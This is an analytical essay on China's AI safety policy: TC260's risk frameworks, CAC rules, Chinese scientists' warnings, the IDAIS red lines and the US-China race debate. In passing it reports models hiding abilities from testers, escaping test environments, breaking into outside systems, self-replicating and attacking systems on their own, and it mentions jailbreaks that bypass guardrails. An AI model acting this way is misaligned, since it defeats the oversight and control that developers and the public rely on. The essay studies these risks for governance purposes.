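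The first edition warned that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the second, TC260 described this as "loss of control" over that knowledge, which is separate from the risk of AI escaping human control. It singled out extremists and terrorists, who might use a model that searches outside documents as it answers. It recommended that developers keep sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably involves such dual-use knowledge. Filtering training data would only partly address the risk TC260 describes, because it does not affect documents that a model retrieves later.

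The third edition has a separate section on cyberattacks, which raises three concerns. First, AI lets people with little skill launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. Second, defenses that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. Third, an agent pursuing a legitimate task may attack another system on its own, which in a severe case could cause a large incident without warning. The third concern involves both misuse and loss of control, because nobody needs to intend the attack. TC260 writes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and testing.

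The second edition contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 pointed out that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything developers build on it, and that criminals could train "malicious models" more easily. It proposed little beyond stronger assessment of how flaws spread. The third edition adds two problems that are hard to solve once a model is public: users can remove the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot update every copy. But in the same entry, TC260 also criticizes closed models for opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. China's wider support for open models probably explains why TC260 presents the two kinds of weakness side by side.

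In 2024, TC260 mentioned jobs vaguely, writing that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". A year later it said much more bluntly that labor was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labor would fall significantly. It also worried that people who rely on AI would lose the ability to learn, do research and create independently. For a government that cares about social stability, these concerns may be more pressing than rogue agents.

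### What companies must do by law

The main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. The same article bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and false or harmful information. Other provisions cover discrimination, intellectual property and personal data. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

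Services must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before they can operate if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning they could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. This legal test is political; a regulator mainly worried about bioweapons or loss of control would more naturally look at a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

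The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt developers who have not yet offered one. A model that escapes from a company's internal test environment would therefore fall outside these rules, although laws against hacking could still apply. Most of the incidents in TC260's third edition happened during tests, which the measures do not cover.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that political content is the largest part of the CAC's enforcement, though its share is hard to express as a percentage. Sheehan and Singer describe privacy, discrimination and labor as supplementary to political content in the binding rules, and the CAC's 2025 standards also rank political content first. Even TC260's technical entries reflect this concern. In the third edition, TC260 explains that attackers trick a model into ignoring its guardrails so that it will "output illegal information".

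Security officials share the priority. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI in a government magazine in September 2026. The first was that hostile forces could threaten political security by using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and wage "cognitive warfare" against China. The second was cyberattacks, for which he cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the third was leaks of secrets through foreign AI products. The others were foreign monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. In the summary in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, people or governments are behind nearly all of the harm, and none of the six risks is an AI system that acts against its users' wishes.

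China's binding rules cover more than political content. China requires labels on AI-generated material, and its rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors. These rules protect people from deception and emotional harm, but they still concern what a system shows or says to its users, which a regulator can observe from outside.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has not changed this much. Its new clause on AI "does not establish detailed compliance obligations", according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but it puts AI governance into statute and gives later regulations a legal basis. Concordia AI reads the clause mainly as a policy signal and notes that it does not directly address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. A ministry could now cite the law to support mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities,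 but the clause itself does not require companies to do that testing.

Emergency plans show the same gap. The Politburo session of April 2025 called for emergency response, and five months later TC260 published practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI found that the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks. Officials so far have a general procedure for AI incidents, but no published plan for a model that has copied itself onto outside servers.

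### The warnings of 2026

Loss of control has entered Chinese regulation more through concern about agents than through theories of superintelligence. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behavior, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. It also says users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say.

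On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get around test environments, cross safety boundaries and attack real production systems. TC260 used very similar terms in its third edition two weeks later.

The regulator's warning about AI and biology, which AI Safety in China reported the same month, is so far backed by less concrete action. In April 2026, TC260 published its priorities for standards: grading the security of applications, measuring the maturity of companies' safety capabilities, humanlike services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Concordia AI treats these as the most immediate plans of TC260's new AI safety group. Agents and guardrails are relevant to loss of control, and guardrails could also stop a model from giving advice on pathogens, but no item on the list is specifically about biological weapons.

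State testing has a similar shortfall. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. The results it published in 2025 had covered only hallucination and the safety of coding models. In its first results of 2026, agents that run on personal devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is some evidence that Chinese developers have worked hardest on harmful content, the risk that regulators have policed longest.

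### Draft laws and the first likely test

A general AI law could turn some of this guidance into legal duties. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500. For now, the detailed proposals come from scholars, including a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The group's model law would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licenses for high-risk activities. In spring 2026, the group outlined a fourth version, which would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. It would extend these duties to agents.

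The second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft AI law in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, available in translation from ETO AGORA, would apply to activities abroad if they affected China's national security or public interests. The university's scholars wrote in 2026 that risks were moving from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and called for safety standards, emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas, which Concordia AI thinks makes any future AI law more likely to mention extreme risks.

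One plausible cause of the shortage of binding rules is that the leadership cares more about political control than about runaway AI, as the order of its laws suggests. Another is that dangerous behavior is harder to test for than forbidden content. A regulator can ask a chatbot thousands of forbidden questions and count the bad answers, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would resist shutdown or hide an ability. Wang Zhiwei's admission about missing tests supports this second explanation. The two are also connected, because the CAC has spent years building tools to inspect content and has only recently begun to build them for model behavior. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* suggests a third explanation, that before Mythos arrived, Chinese officials had raised AI safety for discussion but were still undecided about it.

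China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which may arrive well before any general AI law. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. Most of TC260's standards are voluntary, so a mandatory one would be a significant change. Its effect will depend largely on whether it applies to models during internal testing and whether developers must delay releasing models that fail to meet it. If the final text covers only permissions and data leaks in commercial products, China will still address loss of control mostly through guidance.

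## What do Chinese scientists and advisers think about catastrophic risk?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists have warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Others expect to make AI safe through engineering, and at least one veteran thinks today's methods are so unreliable that they already pose a control problem. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues hold each view, because most of the evidence is speeches, papers and open letters by a few prominent people.

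### Scientists who fear the worst

According to MIRI, Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner associated with CnAISDA, warned soon after the network's launch that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. He also called for attention to "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. Deception matters because developers judge a model largely by its behavior, and good test results prove little if the model can recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

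Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given the bluntest warnings. He told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought finding such reasons might take decades. Elsewhere he argued that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other forms of life. Zeng therefore attributes much of the problem to how humans behave. His comparison is a reason not to assume that a powerful AI will be benevolent, but it doesn't explain how better human behavior would shape an AI's goals.

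Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, now works at Tsinghua University, where he founded an AI research institute. In 2023 he compared AI to nuclear technology and said humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote both him and Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University. Fang wrote in 2020, before ChatGPT, that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. Wasil and Durgin also cite a paper by Peking University computer scientists who thought an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities, would be catastrophic by default.

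Fu Ying, who speaks for CnAISDA, is a former vice foreign minister, not a scientist. She probably matters to this group mainly because she can get officials and foreign governments to listen to its concerns.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks engineers should work on safety alongside capability. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com. He calls his approach the "AI-45° Law" because a technology that advances equally on both follows a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. He has often complained that safety research lags behind. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based largely on Chinese-language sources, notes that METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph shortly before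 Zhou introduced his, so he may have borrowed the idea.

The rule is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on how somebody scales the axes. The rule also doesn't specify what a developer should do when safety falls behind. The developer could hold back its next model or hire more safety researchers, but only holding back the model would slow development. This flexibility makes the rule easy to reconcile with the Party's formula, which gives development and *anquan* equal weight.

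Zhou and his coauthors also proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which sorts safety techniques into three layers:

- *Approximate alignment* uses basic training, such as showing a model examples of good answers, to bring its behavior roughly into line with what people want.
- The *intervenable* layer lets people examine and correct the system more precisely.
- In the *reflectable* layer, the system examines its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values.

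They thought that OpenAI's o1, then a new model that reasoned at length before answering, had already partly reached the third layer. They also expected AI's safety to depend more on the upper two layers as it gains autonomy. Logogram finds the ladder close to leading Western ideas but questions its order. Some of the ladder's entries, such as methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are research goals rather than techniques a developer could use today, so it works better as a research agenda than as a plan for making AGI safe.

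Zhou says his laboratory is moving from making AI safe to making "safe AI", with safety built in from the start. Its main example is the model SafeWork-R1. Its developers trained the model on written-out reasoning, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Logogram sees no obvious fundamental difference from how other companies train their strongest models. Still, the essay credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities, so Zhou has committed resources to safety as well as arguing for it.

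He also has an official channel for it as chair of TC260's AI safety working group. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing one another's test results, according to Concordia AI.

### Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and the limits of present methods

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has views that are harder to classify. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented engineers from building a "superbrain" that surpassed the human one. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of AGI risk. They attributed the risk to models that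 nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that people cannot control. To give AGI human values, they suggested evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, but then wrote that this would be extremely difficult and that only copying a whole human brain in software would work.

Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he told an interviewer that the answer was to speed up defenses, not to slow capabilities. He said people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. In the same interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram considers implausible. Signing the letter is hard to reconcile with his later view unless he saw the pause as time to build defenses. Logogram adds that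 BAAI has not produced much safety research, so he doesn't appear to have steered his own institution toward defenses.

Huang also distinguishes dangers that alarm everyone at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertilizers. He puts the flood of poor AI-generated text in the second group. Since 2015 he has consistently forecast that AGI will arrive around 2045, which may be one reason he doesn't treat a halt as urgent.

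Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, is the clearest critic of present methods among the three scientists in Logogram's essay. He divides AI into three generations. The first relied on hand-written rules and was rigid. The second, which includes today's chatbots, learns from data but is fragile and hard to explain or control. A third generation would have to combine knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power to overcome these faults.

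In a 2022 speech, Zhang said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". At the time, he worried about deepfake fraud and dismissed the risk of AI-made weapons. He wanted laws against deliberate misuse, and for accidents he recommended thorough testing, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

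Zhang does worry about the long term, however. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them. He also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. That view is hard to reconcile with the official principle that AI must always remain under human control. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products and benefits when customers worry about unreliable models.

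Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, has instead questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers are debating. He said that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that this is the wrong conclusion, citing Kimi K3's escape from a test environment. The escape is good evidence against Xu's premise, though it doesn't show that Chinese systems pose every danger that American ones do.

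### The joint statements

Most Western readers know these scientists through documents they signed with foreign colleagues. The longest-running source of these is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group first met near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* gives the central warning of the statement from that meeting, that uncontrolled frontier development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". The participants also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They proposed red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them and all its copies.

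The second dialogue, in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, said where those lines should be. The scientists wanted to prohibit developing AI systems that can:

- replicate or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction
- conduct cyberattacks.

BAAI cohosted the meeting, and Huang Tiejun and Xue Lan took part along with Yao. The next day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organizers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This did not commit the officials to anything, but the proposal was somewhat familiar to them, since TC260's technical document of late February had warned developers about deception and self-replication.

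The Beijing lines now look more demanding than in 2024. TC260's latest framework describes models that have hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems. On a literal reading, developers have already built systems that the signatories wanted to prohibit. The statement was a recommendation, so developers did not have to comply.

A third dialogue, in Venice later in 2024, addressed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could later set standards and verify how countries applied them, and governments could refuse market access to those that did not comply. Each state would inspect its own companies, which is probably why scientists from rival countries could agree on the design. China and the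 United States would still have to trust each other's inspectors or find a way to check them.

The dialogue returned to China in July 2025 and produced a "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety. By the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the participants had shifted toward more immediate threats. They warned that attackers with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Tsinghua's summary still includes loss of control, but as one of the "challenges ahead". The signatories may have found it easier to ask for action on cyberattacks and biological misuse because governments already fear hackers and pathogens.

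Yao and Zhang had gone much further in October 2025, when they signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In a newsletter, the organizer, the Future of Life Institute, reported almost 65,000 signatures and named Yao among the scientists. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang. The institute also lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives, without naming his company. The chief executive of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, has that name, but it is common and the signatory may be someone else.

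These signatures are some of the best evidence that respected Chinese scientists can publicly go beyond official policy on this subject. In his major statements on AI, Xi has never proposed refraining from building a class of system. After signing, Yao remained a dean at Tsinghua and presented his team's work at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai the following July.

### Machines that improve themselves

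Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, links the most speculative warnings to current research. Concordia AI says the subject was on the agenda of its forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Bengio spoke. Two months later, TC260 expressed concern about self-improving AI in the third edition of its framework.

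Chinese speakers had raised the danger at the conference before. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng had briefed the Politburo at its study session on AI that April, but there is no public record of whether he gave the leaders the same warning. At an earlier forum, a panelist identified as Professor Yang named self-replication and self-improvement as his main worries, and the panel agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe, according to Concordia AI.

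According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on AI self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If she is right, searching Chinese papers for a translation of "recursive self-improvement" will miss some of the relevant research.

### What researchers have counted

Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both China and the United States worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Theirs is one of the few comparisons of experts in the two countries with a stated method. They started with the usual Chinese term for AGI, used it to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched for public statements containing these terms. They gave priority to officials and to people at institutions that advise officials.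 Durgin translated the statements that had no English version. They followed a similar procedure for the United States.

Wasil and Durgin's search could show that such worries existed in China, but not how common they were. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and deliberately left out debates about whether those risks were plausible, so a Chinese professor who dismissed the risks would not have appeared in their results. They call their method subjective and describe the Chinese scholars who feared existential risk as an "influential minority". Their published selection is also small, with only seven Chinese quotations on safety and security. Three of these come from one TC260 document, and two of those three concern forbidden content.

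Publication counts avoid some of these problems because writing a paper takes far more work than adding a signature. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. The subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. These figures predate DeepSeek's breakthrough and the incidents of 2026, so they serve only as a baseline. Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026.

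Chinese AI safety researchers have continued to study topics close to those of Western laboratories. In late 2025, according to Concordia AI, they published work on measuring how readily AI agents copy themselves and on stopping people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. A researcher may study self-replication because the problem is interesting or because funding is available, so a paper on it does not prove that its author expects a catastrophe.

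A reader commenting on Logogram's essay searched a map of scientific literature built at Georgetown University and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than a tenth of the papers were Chinese. Most of those listed concerned older problems, such as inputs designed to fool a model and the difficulty of explaining its decisions. This was a quick search by one person, but it suggests that much of what counts as Chinese safety research has little to do with extreme risk.

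There appears to be no representative survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on catastrophic risk. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Tse knows the people involved unusually well, but this is his informed impression, and the experts he meets are more likely than most to care about these risks.

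### Who signs and who stays silent

The same few names keep appearing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety research, lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Tse on its fourteen-member steering committee. Counting statements instead of people therefore overestimates how many Chinese experts are worried. These scientists are also unusual in being senior, well known abroad and secure enough to take a public position. Younger researchers who build models at Alibaba or DeepSeek rarely have all those advantages.

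A low number of signatures can also mislead. In May 2023 more than 370 people signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names the three as Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua. They made up less than 1 percent of the signatories, although Wasil and Durgin cite an estimate that 26 percent of the world's top AI researchers came from China in 2022. The gap is too large to reflect opinion alone. The Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit that organized the statement, could reach Americans much more easily than researchers in Beijing.

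Political pressure can lead Chinese experts to overstate or understate their concern about AI risk. Logogram notes that a prominent expert may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, and that some may talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted thinkers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's ambitions for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain scientists and companies. But most of the remarks in Logogram's essay come from Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so it is unlikely that Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were speaking mainly to impress foreigners.

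Speaking publicly about catastrophic risk may also have become harder for Chinese scientists. In September 2026, after American AI executives called for slower development, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman criticized "fearmongering", and state newspapers described the proposal as a way to hold China back. A Chinese scientist who signs another call for a ban could now appear to side with those executives. Fewer Chinese signatures on the next statement wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer Chinese scientists are worried.

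## Does China see itself in a race with the United States?

Chinese leaders clearly think they are competing with the United States, but their goal is less clear. "The AI race" can mean a race to build AGI or superintelligence first, to spread AI through the economy, or to stop depending on foreign technology. China's plans contain a great deal about adoption and independence but very little about AGI. Observers disagree about how much to infer from the limited attention to AGI.

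### What the plans ask for

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Of China's major plans, this one looks most like an entry in a race because it sets both a ranking and a deadline. But China could meet the goal through strong companies, good research and wide use of AI, without building AGI. Xi has also used competitive language, telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "win superiority" in AI.

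The 2025 AI Plus initiative focuses on AI adoption, and AGI and superintelligence do not appear in it. It resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 program, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with China's demographic problems. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that AI Plus fits this habit. The NDRC, the state planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries can compete hard over such technologies, but getting one first does not bring a permanent win.

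In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI). Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes an official passage with nearly the same wording, which lists AGI after multimodal models, agents, robots and swarm intelligence. The word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to a date, a budget or a method. Still, AI Plus had no such clause, and a ministry that wanted to fund AGI research could now cite this one.

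The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", and the newsletter High Capacity argues that the few official texts that use it seem to mean something closer to this. Companies also use the term loosely. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

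In July 2026, Chinese laboratories fairly consistently defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). That definition is ambitious and close to many American ones. The main difference is in what people expect to happen once AGI is achieved. Many American advocates of a race think the winner would gain a lasting and perhaps decisive advantage, while the Chinese developers described AGI as useful and didn't treat it as a finish line.

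### Self-reliance and the American chips

The race for independence has the clearest backing from the leadership. In 2018, weeks after US sanctions nearly crippled the telecom company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) trace self-reliance as a national priority through the 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans, which cover 2016 to 2025. The priority predates ChatGPT and the broad US chip controls of October 2022, though the controls probably strengthened it. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 toward methods that need less computing power, but they cannot show that the controls caused the shift.

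China is still far from independent in AI chips. Engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese developers still train their strongest models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China.

Chinese leaders and scholars mostly describe the US controls as containment. Xi made this argument in July 2026 when he complained about "overstretching the national security concept". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a think-tank essay and not an official statement, argues in more detail that Washington follows a "binary logic" of keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. It cites as evidence Secretary of State Marco Rubio's remark that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country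 that could copy it and leapfrog the United States.

Transformer reports that the Biden administration's export controls were partly driven by concern about AGI and a belief that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. That is a security argument about relative power, and it has little to do with whether AI systems malfunction. An American official could reply that keeping powerful AI out of a rival's military is a form of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but a Chinese reader has no reason to find the American version reassuring.

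Several Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that US chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing. They said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power. This argument is self-interested. Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so many of the extra chips would probably go into training larger models. The argument would be more persuasive if a company had said how much testing it would add.

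Accusations of copying get a similar reception. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to *distill* American models, which means training other models on their answers. Writers at Fudan University discuss the memorandum as another source of pressure for tighter controls, alongside a bill on chipmaking equipment and a report in which Anthropic urged Washington to preserve its lead. It could be true both that Chinese companies copied American models and that Washington is using the charge to contain China.

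China has been slow to buy chips that the United States allows it to buy, which would be odd if it were sprinting to AGI. During Trump's visit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Each could buy up to 75,000, or roughly 750,000 in total. By May 25 Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own".

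The Fudan writers blame the terms of sale. Rules from January 2026 give Washington a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The writers say this raises Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting the terms could look like recognizing American authority over China's supply chain. They also doubt that the supply would be stable, which is reasonable after several rule changes. These explanations are compatible with Trump's. Chinese-made chips held more than 41 percent of the domestic AI accelerator market in 2025, and large imports of H200s could take customers from Huawei just as its production expands.

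Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for Sinica Podcast, connects the hard line on Nvidia imports to Xi's July speech. She thinks Beijing is prioritizing AI's long-term development over a sprint to build the most advanced model. That seems right but incomplete, because China gives up less than it appears to by holding back on H200s when its leading developers can rent better chips abroad.

### The claim that Americans invented the race

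Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued against it in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). He doesn't deny that the two countries compete in AI, but he has written elsewhere that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

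Some of his evidence comes from The Wire China, where he and Loke report that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a crash program like the Manhattan Project. Most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. One of his co-authors adds in Transformer that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, a step that a state-led attempt to build AGI at scale would need.

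Their best evidence is how Beijing responded when it had a reason to change course. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that roughly matched the Western frontier. A government intent on winning a race to AGI would probably have concentrated money and chips on those companies. China's government mainly pushed harder for adoption through AI Plus.

Critics of the race narrative also question American motives. Transformer reports that as early as 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". American companies have since invoked China to argue for more data centers and against regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a simpler objection,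 that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this view, the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces that narrative largely to officials and pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security.

Companies can profit from a true claim, so the history of lobbying is only a reason to check the claim. The argument has to rest on evidence about Beijing's behavior, and some of that evidence is getting old. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in September 2025, before the Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI and before the strongest models of 2026 came out. China's standards committee now writes that AI shows signs of improving itself, which suggests that at least some official advisers take rapid progress more seriously than they did before.

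In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach the same conclusion more cautiously, finding that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also doubt that Washington is fully committed to racing, because it loosened its own export controls to let H200 chips go to China.

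### Reasons to think China is racing anyway

Other analysts do see a race. In a study of AI development in Wuhan, CSET treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that China and the United States are racing to AGI, and calls AGI a goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

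The plainest evidence comes from the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the goal after that is superintelligence. Any national project would depend on these companies, among others, but their resources fall far short of their ambitions. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The Fudan essay cites Stanford's AI Index, which put private AI investment in the United States at roughly 23 times China's.

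Private investment is a poor measure of a state's effort, though. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to invest 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion. That total doesn't separate spending on frontier models from spending on chips, factories or robots. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will support it as a national champion. Central and local governments are seeking stakes in other startups. Beijing might want influence over strategic companies for many reasons, but a stake in DeepSeek would make it easier to direct the company's research later.

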